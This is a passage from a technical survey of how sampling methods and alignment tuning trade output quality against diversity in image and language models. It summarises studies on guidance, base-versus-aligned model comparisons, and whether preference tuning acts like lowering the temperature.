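Diversity rises in all six rows, but precision falls in four. Sadat and colleagues correctly object that a model with little variety can have artificially high precision, but this doesn't show that image quality did not fall in those four tasks. Fixing the guidance scale at a high value also favours CADS, just as fixing a high temperature favoured min-p.

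A fairer test compares each method at its best guidance scale. On 512 × 512 ImageNet images, CADS gave the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 an FID of 2.31. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report 3.04 for the same model with ordinary guidance and 2.40 with guidance in a limited interval. The two papers may have used slightly different sampling and evaluation code, so the gap between 2.31 and 2.40 means little, but both methods clearly beat a well-tuned guidance scale. The drops in precision suggest that some trade-off remains, so Sadat and colleagues' claim that CADS "resolves a long-standing trade-off" goes further than these results.

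### Have newer image models moved outward?

*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) compares text-to-image models on how well their images match the prompt, how varied the images are and how realistic they look. It varies each model's sampling settings and plots the best combinations of these three qualities. Successive models don't necessarily offer better combinations, even when sampling methods improve.

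More recent models were better than earlier ones on consistency and realism but significantly less diverse. By these measures, developers had exchanged diversity for quality without improving the trade-off itself. On a dataset of images from different parts of the world, the first version of latent diffusion models tended to do better than more recent models on all three measures, so some of the newer models had a worse trade-off there. The comparison covers models available by mid-2024 and doesn't isolate the cause, which could be the training data, the tuning or the default settings.

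### Guidance in text diffusion models

Some language models also use diffusion, filling in a sequence of masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Exploring More to Solve More* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a guidance method for these models, Semantic-Aware Kernel Entropy (SAKE). At each pass, it raises the logits of tokens whose meaning differs from that of nearby tokens in the same text.

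For any guidance that adds γ times a signal ψ to the logits z, the researchers show how the entropy H of the next token starts to change:

dH/dγ at γ = 0 equals −Cov(z, ψ)

Lowering the temperature corresponds to using the logits as the signal. The covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative, so entropy can only fall or stay the same. With SAKE's signal, the covariance can be positive or negative, so SAKE can flatten the distribution when the text is becoming repetitive and leave it sharp otherwise. A high temperature flattens it in both cases.

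In one example, the unguided model was asked for five creative prompts for a picture of a dog, and it put a blue sky in the background of all five, including one of a dog asleep in bed. With SAKE, the five prompts described different breeds in different settings. However, this variety is within a single output, and the method never compares one output with another.

Zhang and colleagues report that SAKE achieves a better trade-off between quality and diversity than temperature does in four tasks, from arithmetic series to story continuation. For the two writing tasks, they measure diversity by the share of distinct word pairs and quality by perplexity, which favors predictable text. Neither score measures whether readers would find the stories more varied or as good.

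The programming evaluation checks correctness and also measures variety across attempts. On the HumanEval benchmark, SAKE raised the share of problems that LLaDA-8B, a text diffusion model, solved within 32 attempts from 41.1% to 55.8%, while the share solved on the first attempt fell from 32.9% to 32.0%. But these results are for a temperature of 0.2, where the unguided model repeats itself. At a temperature of 0.7, the unguided model solved about as many problems within 32 attempts as SAKE did at 0.2, so SAKE offered little benefit on this measure beyond what a higher temperature provides.

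## What measurements show for base and aligned language models

Most comparisons of base and aligned language models find that the aligned version produces better but less varied outputs. However, a low diversity score can reflect a narrower writing style rather than fewer ideas, and by some measures the aligned model's outputs are also more diverse.

### Precision and recall against human text

Le Bronnec and colleagues were the first to measure precision and recall separately for large chat models. They tested Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They also tested Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model built on Llama-2, and two base models from the Pythia family. They calculated the scores with the neighbour-ball method, using 4,000 texts per model.

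In one task, the models continued web articles from their first ten words. Base models received only those words. Chat models received an instruction to continue the text, followed by the first nine words, and the researchers placed the tenth word at the start of the reply. This stopped the chat models from opening with a phrase such as "Sure! Here is", which would have made their texts easy to tell from web articles.

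Measured against real web articles, the chat models' texts had higher precision and lower recall than those of their base versions. Repeated runs gave similar scores, with standard deviations of about 0.005 for precision and 0.011 for recall. MAUVE scores did not clearly differ between base and chat models, presumably because higher precision offset lower recall. Larger models had higher recall.

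These results have two limits. The models continued openings from many different articles, so recall measures diversity across prompts rather than among continuations of the same prompt. The researchers also ran each model at a single sampling setting, such as a temperature of 0.6 for all the Llama-2 models, so the comparison can't show whether a chat model at a higher temperature would match its base version on both scores.

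In another task, the models wrote biographies after reading a varying number of examples. The reference texts were opening summaries from Wikipedia biographies that editors had marked as good or featured articles. More examples raised the precision of both the base and chat models. They also raised the chat models' recall considerably, but it levelled off after a few examples and stayed below that of the base models.

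### Lost variety or a narrower register

Recall depends on style as well as content, so the chat models may have lost registers, or styles of language suited to particular settings, rather than ideas. Suppose web text covers four topics in four registers (news reports, forum posts, advertisements and diary entries), with all 16 combinations equally common. A chat model that covers every topic but writes only news reports has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. A model that writes only about sport, but in all four registers, gets the same scores. A user looking for varied ideas would find far more of them in the first model than in the second.

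Chat models' recall fell but their precision rose, which suggests that most of their texts lie close to real ones. If the models had moved to a register that web text doesn't contain, precision should have fallen too. This argument isn't conclusive, because outliers among the real texts can enlarge the balls used to measure precision and so inflate it. The results are consistent with chat models keeping to one part of what people write online, perhaps the tidier, more article-like prose. That reduces variety, but the loss may be mostly in the range of registers.

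The biography experiment suggests that register doesn't fully explain the chat models' lower recall. A few examples in the prompt are enough to show a model how Wikipedia biographies sound, yet the chat models' recall never reached that of the base models. The recall they did regain is harder to interpret, because the examples also show people with different names, professions and lives. Le Bronnec and colleagues credit this variety for the improvement. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the reference texts in an assistant's style before measuring recall, much as the study of machine-written mathematics problems rewrote GSM8K.

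### Combining two models token by token

Repeated answers to the same prompt also show a large gap. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3-8B produced 3.15 times as many clusters of meaning as the aligned version. Their method, Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo), uses both models to write a single answer. The best version works as follows:

1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token, given the same prompt and the text so far.
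2. If the aligned model's likeliest token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model supplies the token.
3. Otherwise, the base model supplies it if its own highest probability is below a threshold γ, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. If not, the aligned model supplies it.
4. The chosen token joins the text, and the process repeats. Control passes between the models only at word boundaries.

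The base model generates more of the text as γ increases, so varying γ traces a curve of quality against diversity for the combined models, just as varying temperature does for a single model.

Having a base model start an answer and an aligned model finish it can work better than using either model alone. Suppose the base model names four good travel destinations equally often but finishes its answer well only 25% of the time, while the aligned model always names Yellowstone and always finishes well. If one model is picked at random to write each whole answer, 62.5% of answers are good and the effective number of destinations is about 2.9. If the base model supplies only the destination and the aligned model writes the rest, every answer is good and the effective number is four. This requires the aligned model to write well about places it would almost never name itself.

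To compare whole curves, the researchers use the area under each one, which they call coverage. On NoveltyBench prompts, averaged over many pairs of diversity and quality measures, the results were:

| Method | Coverage, lexical diversity | Coverage, semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Aligned model alone | 0.273 | 0.128 |
| Two aligned models, same switching rule | 0.022 | 0.006 |
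| Base and aligned, switching at random | 0.493 | 0.409 |
| Base and aligned, best rule | 0.495 | 0.452 |

The combination needs a base model, since combining two aligned models achieves almost nothing. But random switching comes close to the best rule and has higher semantic coverage than a rule based on the base model's probabilities alone (0.397). Wang and colleagues note that random switching contributes nothing to the frontier when diversity is measured by semantic entropy, which groups outputs by meaning. The switching rule evidently matters for some measures, but much of the gain in area comes just from mixing the models.

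Coverage is also higher for methods that reach a wide range of settings, so it doesn't show where one curve lies above another. To measure that, the researchers calculated each method's share of the overall frontier. Across three datasets, BACo contributed 40.5% of the frontier for semantic diversity and the aligned model alone contributed 29.2%. For lexical diversity, the aligned model contributed 49.0% and BACo 24.9%, which the researchers attribute to long, low-quality texts at high temperatures.

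Four expert annotators compared BACo with the aligned model at settings where their average rewards were almost equal (5.85 and 5.93). They judged BACo's outputs more diverse in 79.0% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 63.9% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, though their agreement on diversity was only fair (kappa 0.27). On NoveltyBench, they rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model's at 2.83, so they must have noticed something that the reward model's scores did not reflect. In an automatic test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, again at matched reward, 15% of BACo's output pairs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

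Together, these results are good evidence that changing an aligned model's temperature doesn't give the best possible trade-off between quality and diversity of meaning. BACo defines a probability distribution over outputs just as a single model does, so its better combinations of quality and diversity show that at least some of the variety lost in alignment could have been kept without lowering quality. The base model contributes most near the start of an answer, which suggests that much of this variety depends on a few early choices. Raising γ still increases diversity at the expense of quality, however, and high values make the system more likely to end its answers too early.

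### Counting only the usable outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety among unusable outputs has little practical value. They measure "effective semantic diversity", which in its simplest form is the number of different usable outputs divided by the number of attempts.

Their main test uses 108 programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task, and the researchers ran them on test inputs. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns a result for every input. Two valid programs count as the same if they always return the same results, even if their code differs.

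This way of counting can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 20% of a base model's programs work, spread evenly over 20 behaviours, while 90% of an aligned model's programs work, spread evenly over only four. In ten attempts, the base model produces an average of 1.9 working programs with different behaviours, and the aligned model produces 3.7. The base model's working programs are more varied, and probably its programs overall are too, but on average eight of its ten attempts fail.

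The ranking can also depend on the number of attempts. In 100 attempts, the same base model produces an average of 12.7 different working programs, while the aligned model produces four. A user who can easily check outputs and generate many of them may therefore still prefer the base model.

The experiments compare versions of Llama-2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tülu models built on them. Each base model has versions with supervised fine-tuning only and versions with preference tuning. The table gives effect sizes, the change from supervised fine-tuning in standard deviations:

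| Measure | Change with DPO | Change with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programs: validity | +0.51 | +3.19 |
| Programs: embedding diversity | −1.52 | −2.29 |
| Programs: effective semantic diversity | +0.39 | +2.49 |
| Stories: quality | +1.52 | +5.79 |
| Stories: diversity regardless of quality | −1.61 | −4.67 |
| Stories: effective semantic diversity | +0.96 | +2.76 |

(The gains in validity and effective diversity with DPO on programs are not statistically significant.)

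Preference tuning lowers diversity when the measure ignores quality and raises it when the measure excludes poor outputs. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, reinforcement learning sharply reduced semantic diversity (effect size −3.12). The aligned models therefore scored higher on the second kind of measure because they produced more valid programs, even though those programs were more repetitive.

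Details of the formulas may have affected the size of these gains. For programs, the researchers used a version of the score that compares pairs of outputs, because the simple count is misleading for groups of different sizes. As printed, the pairwise formula counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. If 16 of 32 programs fail and the other 16 all do the same thing, the score is 0.52. A model gets the same score if all 32 programs work and are split equally between two behaviours, although it has twice as many working behaviours.

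For stories, no test can establish validity, so GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair of stories is:

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Two stories with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.20, while two that are more alike, with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.5, score 0.41. Because quality enters the formula twice, a judge that favours the style of preference-tuned models could greatly affect the result.

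Effective diversity combines quality and diversity in one number. A higher score for the aligned model means that it better suits a user who has a fixed number of attempts and can discard bad outputs. Both models may still lie on the same quality-diversity frontier, so the higher score doesn't establish that alignment moved the frontier outward.

### Preference tuning compared with supervised fine-tuning

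Comparing a base model with a finished chat model doesn't show which stage of training reduced its variety. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from one version of LLaMA-7B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trained it further with DPO and three other methods:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic RLHF recipe.
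- Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single outputs labelled as good or bad.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model.

They also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. For diversity, they drew 16 responses to each prompt and averaged three scores, based on embeddings, on whether one response implies another, and on word sequences. Llama-3.1-70B judged factuality and conciseness by whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer, and it also supplied the judgments for safety. On test prompts similar to the training prompts, at a temperature of 1.0, the results were:

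| Method | Diversity | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.469 | 0.740 | 0.612 | 0.860 |
| PPO | 0.480 | 0.776 | 0.621 | 0.959 |
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.765 | 0.431 | 0.966 |
| KTO | 0.459 | 0.797 | 0.401 | 0.980 |
| ORPO | 0.485 | 0.776 | 0.619 | 0.934 |

(The table omits best-of-N because its printed diversity figures repeat those of the SFT model almost exactly, and the paper's detailed results leave them blank. The researchers probably didn't measure its diversity separately.)

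Preference tuning did not meaningfully reduce diversity on the averaged score. The methods differed by at most 0.026, while raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the SFT model's score from 0.135 to 0.469. But on the embedding-based score alone, every preference-tuned model except ORPO was less diverse than the SFT model. This loss deserves more weight than the averaged result because embedding-based scores matched human judgment better than vocabulary-based ones in the study by Jain and colleagues.

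ORPO may have kept more variety because it changed the model less. It scored 0.694 for safety on one unfamiliar set of harmful requests, compared with 0.980 for DPO and 0.984 for PPO. The study used one small model and one training run per method, so it can't establish a general link between retained variety and weaker safety.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) studied diversity among simulated people. Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants, which would require simulated people to differ from one another as real people do. Murthy and colleagues simulated people by raising the temperature or by describing a person's age, home town and occupation in the prompt. They then asked each simulated person twice which colour went best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation".

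If one person's two answers differ as much as answers from different people, everyone may be drawing from the same set of associations. If each person is consistent but people disagree with one another, the population is genuinely mixed. The diversity score for a word is therefore the average over simulated people of:

|difference within the person − difference between people| / √2

If one person's two colours differ by 10 units and different people's colours differ by 40, that person contributes 21.2. For real people, the average over all words was 15.8. The formula ignores the sign of each gap before averaging, so identical people who each chose black or white at random would score well above zero, even though their associations wouldn't differ.

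In a second task, respondents judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers used a clustering model to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each item. Among real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models, each model with about 7 billion parameters. None of the ten models matched human diversity, and the aligned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts. In four of the pairs, the counterpart was already fine-tuned, which suggests that the difference comes from preference tuning rather than instruction tuning. But the preferences used in those four pairs came from AI feedback, so the loss may be partly a result of using artificial preferences.

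### Reasoning models and newer releases

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since widely adopted reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compared Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, with aligned Llama models that answer directly. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the reasoning models had a lower branching factor (roughly the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step) at every matched length.

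Whole outputs can still vary widely when the branching factor is low, because entropy adds up over tokens. A branching factor of 1.1 over 1,000 tokens gives about 95 nats of entropy, while a branching factor of 1.5 over 100 tokens gives about 41. A long chain of reasoning can therefore vary more than a short answer, even if each step is more predictable. Much of that variety may be in the wording or the reasoning, and variety in the final answer to an exam question isn't useful.

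Yang also found that a model's own text narrows its later choices. Replacing the beginning of an output with random tokens made the branching factor jump, but it fell again as the model continued writing. This happened in both base and aligned models, so alignment isn't the only source of narrowing within an output.

None of these studies shows how large the gap is for the leading commercial models of 2026. Developers rarely release the base versions of these models, so outside researchers can measure how varied the aligned models' outputs are but not how much variety alignment removed.

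## Is alignment tuning the same as lowering the temperature?

An aligned model behaves in some ways like its base model at a low temperature, but the two are not equivalent. In experiments on some reasoning tasks, lowering the base model's temperature reproduces much of what training achieves. However, raising an aligned model's temperature does not turn it back into the base model, so users cannot rely on this to recover the lost variety.

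### The hypothesis

Under the objective used in preference tuning, the best policy is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to sum to one. Now suppose that the reward has two parts, the real merit u of an output and a bonus for being likely under the reference model:

r(x,y) = u(x,y) + a · ln π_ref(y|x)

Dividing the bonus by β and taking the exponential turns it into another power of π_ref, so the best policy becomes:

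π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β) · exp(u(x,y) / β)

Raising the probability of each whole output to a power γ is the same as sampling at a sequence-level temperature of 1/γ. If a/β is 2, then γ is 3 and the temperature is one third.

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four equally good destinations. With an exponent of 3, these become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%, and the effective number of destinations falls from 3.6 to 2.4. The first destination gains because it was already the most common, not because anyone preferred it on its merits.

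Preference tuning is exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature only if u is the same for every output or increases linearly with the log probability. Otherwise, the factor exp(u/β) changes the distribution in ways that no sequence-level temperature can. In the example of the four destinations, with a = 0 and β = 0.05, a slight human preference for the last one (a reward of 0.14) raises its probability from 10% to 65%, making it the most likely. A temperature can't do this, because it never changes which of two outputs is more likely. It also can't separate outputs that start out equally likely.

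The formula also starts from the reference model, so any variety lost earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, needs a different explanation.

### Do raters favour familiar text?

The sharpening occurs only if *a* is positive. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that *a* is positive because of typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Annotators may therefore favour conventional outputs, and a base model's log probability is a convenient measure of how conventional a text is.

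*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more likely response was also rated more helpful. The estimate of a was 0.57 with likelihoods from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

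This is good evidence that raters favour likelier text, but the likelier of two equally correct responses may also have been clearer or better organized. If so, "bias" may be the wrong word, although the sharpening follows from the formula either way.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimates use log-likelihood per token, whereas the derivation requires the log probability of the whole output. If raters respond to the average per token, the bonus for an output of L tokens is a/L times its total log probability, and the exponent among outputs of that length is 1 + a/(βL). Without dividing by length, an a of 0.57 and Kirk and colleagues' β of 0.05 give an exponent of 12.4, or a temperature of 0.08. Dividing by length gives a temperature of 0.30 for a five-token answer and 0.95 for a 200-token answer. These figures assume that the reward model scores outputs on the same scale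 as the fit. If dividing by length is right, typicality bias could explain why a model always names the same destination but would hardly explain why its long stories are alike.

The same paper proposes a way around the problem that needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The researchers reason that a sharpened model returns the likeliest reply to whatever it receives, and that the likeliest reply to a request for one joke is a single stock joke, while the likeliest set of five covers several. Averaged over models, semantic diversity on a percentage scale was:

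| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of outputs | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list brings most of the gain in diversity, and asking for probabilities as well adds little. Human raters agreed, scoring diversity on a scale from 1 to 4 at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The jokes in a list are not independent draws, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in context and can avoid repeating them. The lists still show that an aligned model can write varied jokes that it almost never gives when asked for one.

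### Tokens and whole outputs

The temperature setting that users control acts on each next token, while the sharpening in the formula acts on whole outputs, and the two can have opposite effects.

Suppose a model's first token is A with a probability of 60% or B with a probability of 40%. A leads to ten equally likely endings, so each complete output starting with A has a probability of 6%. B leads to only one ending, so that output has a probability of 40%.

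A temperature of 0.5 squares probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. If it is applied to the first token, A has a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so A's probability becomes 69%. If it is applied to whole outputs, A's ten outputs have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and B's single output has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so B's probability becomes 82%.

| Sampling | Starts with A | Starts with B | Effective number of outputs |
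|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | 40% | 7.8 |
| Token-level temperature of 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 9.1 |
| Sequence-level temperature of 0.5 | 18% | 82% | 2.5 |

Here the lower token-level temperature increases the variety of outputs, because it favours the branch with more endings. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that token-level and sequence-level temperature differ, and calls the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. Token-level sampling adds up the probabilities of all the endings that can follow a token, then raises the sum to a power. Sequence-level sampling raises each ending's probability to the power before adding them up, which favours a token that leads to a few very likely outputs.

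A user therefore can't reliably undo the sharpening by raising the temperature. Suppose preference tuning has squared the probabilities of whole outputs, so that the model starts with A 18% of the time, down from 60%. A token-level temperature of 2 raises this only to 32%. No temperature can raise it above 50%, because flattening a choice between two tokens can at most make them equally likely.

### One temperature for miscalibrated confidence

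The oldest evidence for the hypothesis concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that RLHF policies appeared very miscalibrated, but that using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem. In a choice between two answers, that temperature lowers a confidence of 95% to 76%. The paper also cites earlier work in which RLHF policies had gender bias scores similar to those of a base model at a lower temperature.

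This is what one would expect if RLHF had mainly lowered the temperature. But the researchers called the test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Calibration tests also tend to use questions with a few short answers, where token-level and sequence-level temperature are almost the same. And a well-calibrated model may still assign the highest probability to different answers than its base model does.

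Later work found a single temperature correction less adequate. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) fitted a temperature to GPT-4's answer probabilities and found that the confidence the model stated in words was still substantially better calibrated. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues observed that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so they developed a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier correction methods. If each token needs its own temperature, RLHF did something more complicated than lower a single temperature.

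*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that aligned models still preferred confident expressions to hedged ones at the highest available temperature. In the same paper, a publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training on scores like these pushes a policy away from hedging, whether or not hedging was common in the reference model. Raising the temperature then makes hedging less rare but can never make it the most likely wording.

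### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Karan and Du tested the hypothesis more directly by sharpening a base model without training it. They sampled from its distribution over whole outputs raised to the fourth power, a sequence-level temperature of 0.25. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly, because it requires a sum over every possible text, so they approximated it as follows:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using the base model at a token-level temperature of 0.25.
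2. Pick a random position in the text so far and write a new continuation from there.
3. Accept the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the base model finds each version, raised to the fourth power, and on how readily the sampler would have proposed each one. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which samples from the intended distribution if repeated enough times. Ten repetitions per block give only an approximation and already require generating almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

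Their comparison was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, applied to mathematics problems. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at the first attempt. (MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.)

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low token-level temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
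| Sequence-level sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening comes close to GRPO on mathematics and science and does slightly better on programming, which GRPO was not trained on. The paper's largest margin, 60 percentage points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, reflects a training run that made the model worse. Sequence-level sharpening also beats a low token-level temperature in all three columns, so the difference between the two matters in practice.

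The results on variety are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. On MATH500, sequence-level sharpening solved more problems than GRPO whenever the model had more than one attempt. With many attempts, it solved as many as the base model, while GRPO's gains tapered off. GRPO's outputs also clustered at the very top of the base model's range of likelihoods, while the sharpened outputs were more spread out. GRPO may correspond to a larger exponent, or it may have changed the model in some other way. Some of the extra spread could also arise because the sampler only approximates the sharpened distribution.

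Sharpening helps only where the base model's most likely outputs are also its best. A replication in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same method, with the same exponent and number of repetitions, to a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.0% at the first attempt, the same as ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while always taking the most likely token solved 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but did no better than always taking the most likely token. Across these problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sharpening whole outputs favours extremely likely text, which can be repetitive,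 as in the likelihood trap of the GPT-2 experiments.

### Matching the entropy does not restore the coverage

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of reversibility. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems at the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained version.

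Several of their observations fit sharpening well. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. For two competition problems, the trained model's solutions looked like the base model's more probable solutions. Training also increased both the number of problems that a model nearly always solved and the number that it never solved, as sharpening does. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and two wrong ones 50% and 30% of the time, raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them leaves the right answer with only 2%. If the right answer had instead started with 50%, it would end up with 87%.

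Training also lowers a model's entropy, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model then solved slightly more problems when given many attempts, but the base model still solved more. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage.

Two models with equal entropy can differ in where their outputs vary. Suppose the base model chooses evenly between two proof strategies, which contributes 0.69 nats, and makes no arithmetic errors. After alignment tuning, the model always picks the first strategy. Raising its temperature may add 0.69 nats in total, but spread over many arithmetic steps, so the model makes more mistakes and still seldom tries the second strategy.

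The result therefore shows that no single token-level temperature can undo the training. Training could still have sharpened the distribution over whole outputs, which a token-level temperature couldn't reverse either. The models in this test learnt from correct answers, and training on human preferences might change a model differently.

### Where in the text the choices disappear

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, or effective number of plausible next tokens, of base and aligned models, using 50 outputs per prompt. Alignment lowered it by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as a factor of ten at the start of an output, where it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

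A uniform temperature would also have its largest effect where the base model has the most choices, so this pattern alone doesn't contradict the hypothesis. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that sequence-level sharpening is also uneven, changing a base model's choices mainly at a few clustered points where several continuations are plausible.

Yang and colleagues propose a different explanation: alignment steers the model towards opening words such as "Sure", after which the base model's distribution is already narrow. To test this, they let the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of each answer and had a small aligned model supply a single word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor fell. Part of that fall may result from the design of the test, since the aligned model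 steps in where the base model is least certain. If this explanation is right, alignment resembles a change of prompt more than a change of temperature, and raising the temperature would spread probability more evenly across the later word choices without removing the opening that narrowed them.

Their measurements by training stage are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. In one set of models, the branching factor on story writing was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. About nine-tenths of the fall came before any preference tuning, so typicality bias in preference data can't have caused that part. In a second family, OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO caused the larger drop in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6%, against 14.9% for supervised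 fine-tuning). Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model more or less varied than its target data, depending on the model and dataset.

### Does the text break down before the variety returns?

At a high temperature, unsuitable tokens may regain probability faster than good alternatives. Suppose an aligned model gives 97% probability to its most likely opening token, a total of 2.9% to ten good alternatives, and a total of 0.1% to 100,000 unsuitable tokens. Its effective number of openings is about 1.2, the figure that Yang and colleagues found for strongly aligned models. At a temperature of 1.5, the good alternatives rise to 12%, but the unsuitable tokens rise to 28%. At a temperature of 2, the unsuitable tokens reach 87%. Each one is still very unlikely, but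 they outnumber the good alternatives 10,000 to one.

With min-p at a p_base of 0.01, a temperature of 1.5 would instead give the favourite 83% of the probability, the good alternatives 17% and the unsuitable tokens none.

No published experiment seems to have raised an aligned model's temperature until its outputs varied as much in meaning as the base model's and then had people read them. Indirect evidence suggests that quality would break down. When Sumita and colleagues tested a range of temperatures, quality fell sharply above 1.0. Yang and colleagues found that the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 63.0% to 50.5% on science and mathematics questions when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removed top-p truncation. That is a fifth of its accuracy, although they describe aligned models as losing less than 10% in such tests. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost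 only 3%. Cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens help but don't appear to be enough, since Wang and colleagues got more varied outputs at the same average reward by combining a base and an aligned model than by using min-p, one such cut-off.

### The probability–quality trade-off

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the same formula for the best policy and derive a constraint on large batches of its outputs. "Quality" in their title means the reward model's score, and "probability" means the probability of an output under the model before alignment. Taking logarithms of the formula gives:

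ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − constant

In a large batch sampled from π*, the average of ln π*(y) is almost certain to be close to a fixed value, minus the entropy of π*. So the average of ln π_ref(y) plus the average of r(y)/β must also be close to a fixed value. If that sum is −50 and β is 0.1, a batch with an average reward of 3 has an average log probability of −80 under the reference model, and a batch with an average reward of 4 has an average of −90. Typical batches with higher average reward therefore contain text that is, on average, less likely under the reference model.

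The experiment sampled 2,000 outputs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF for each of 25 combinations of sampler and temperature. Across batches resampled from these outputs, average reward and average log probability had a correlation of −0.93, but across single outputs, the rank correlation between reward and log probability was 0.38. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a relationship reverses when the data are grouped. Both correlations can hold because the constraint applies to batch averages, not to single outputs.

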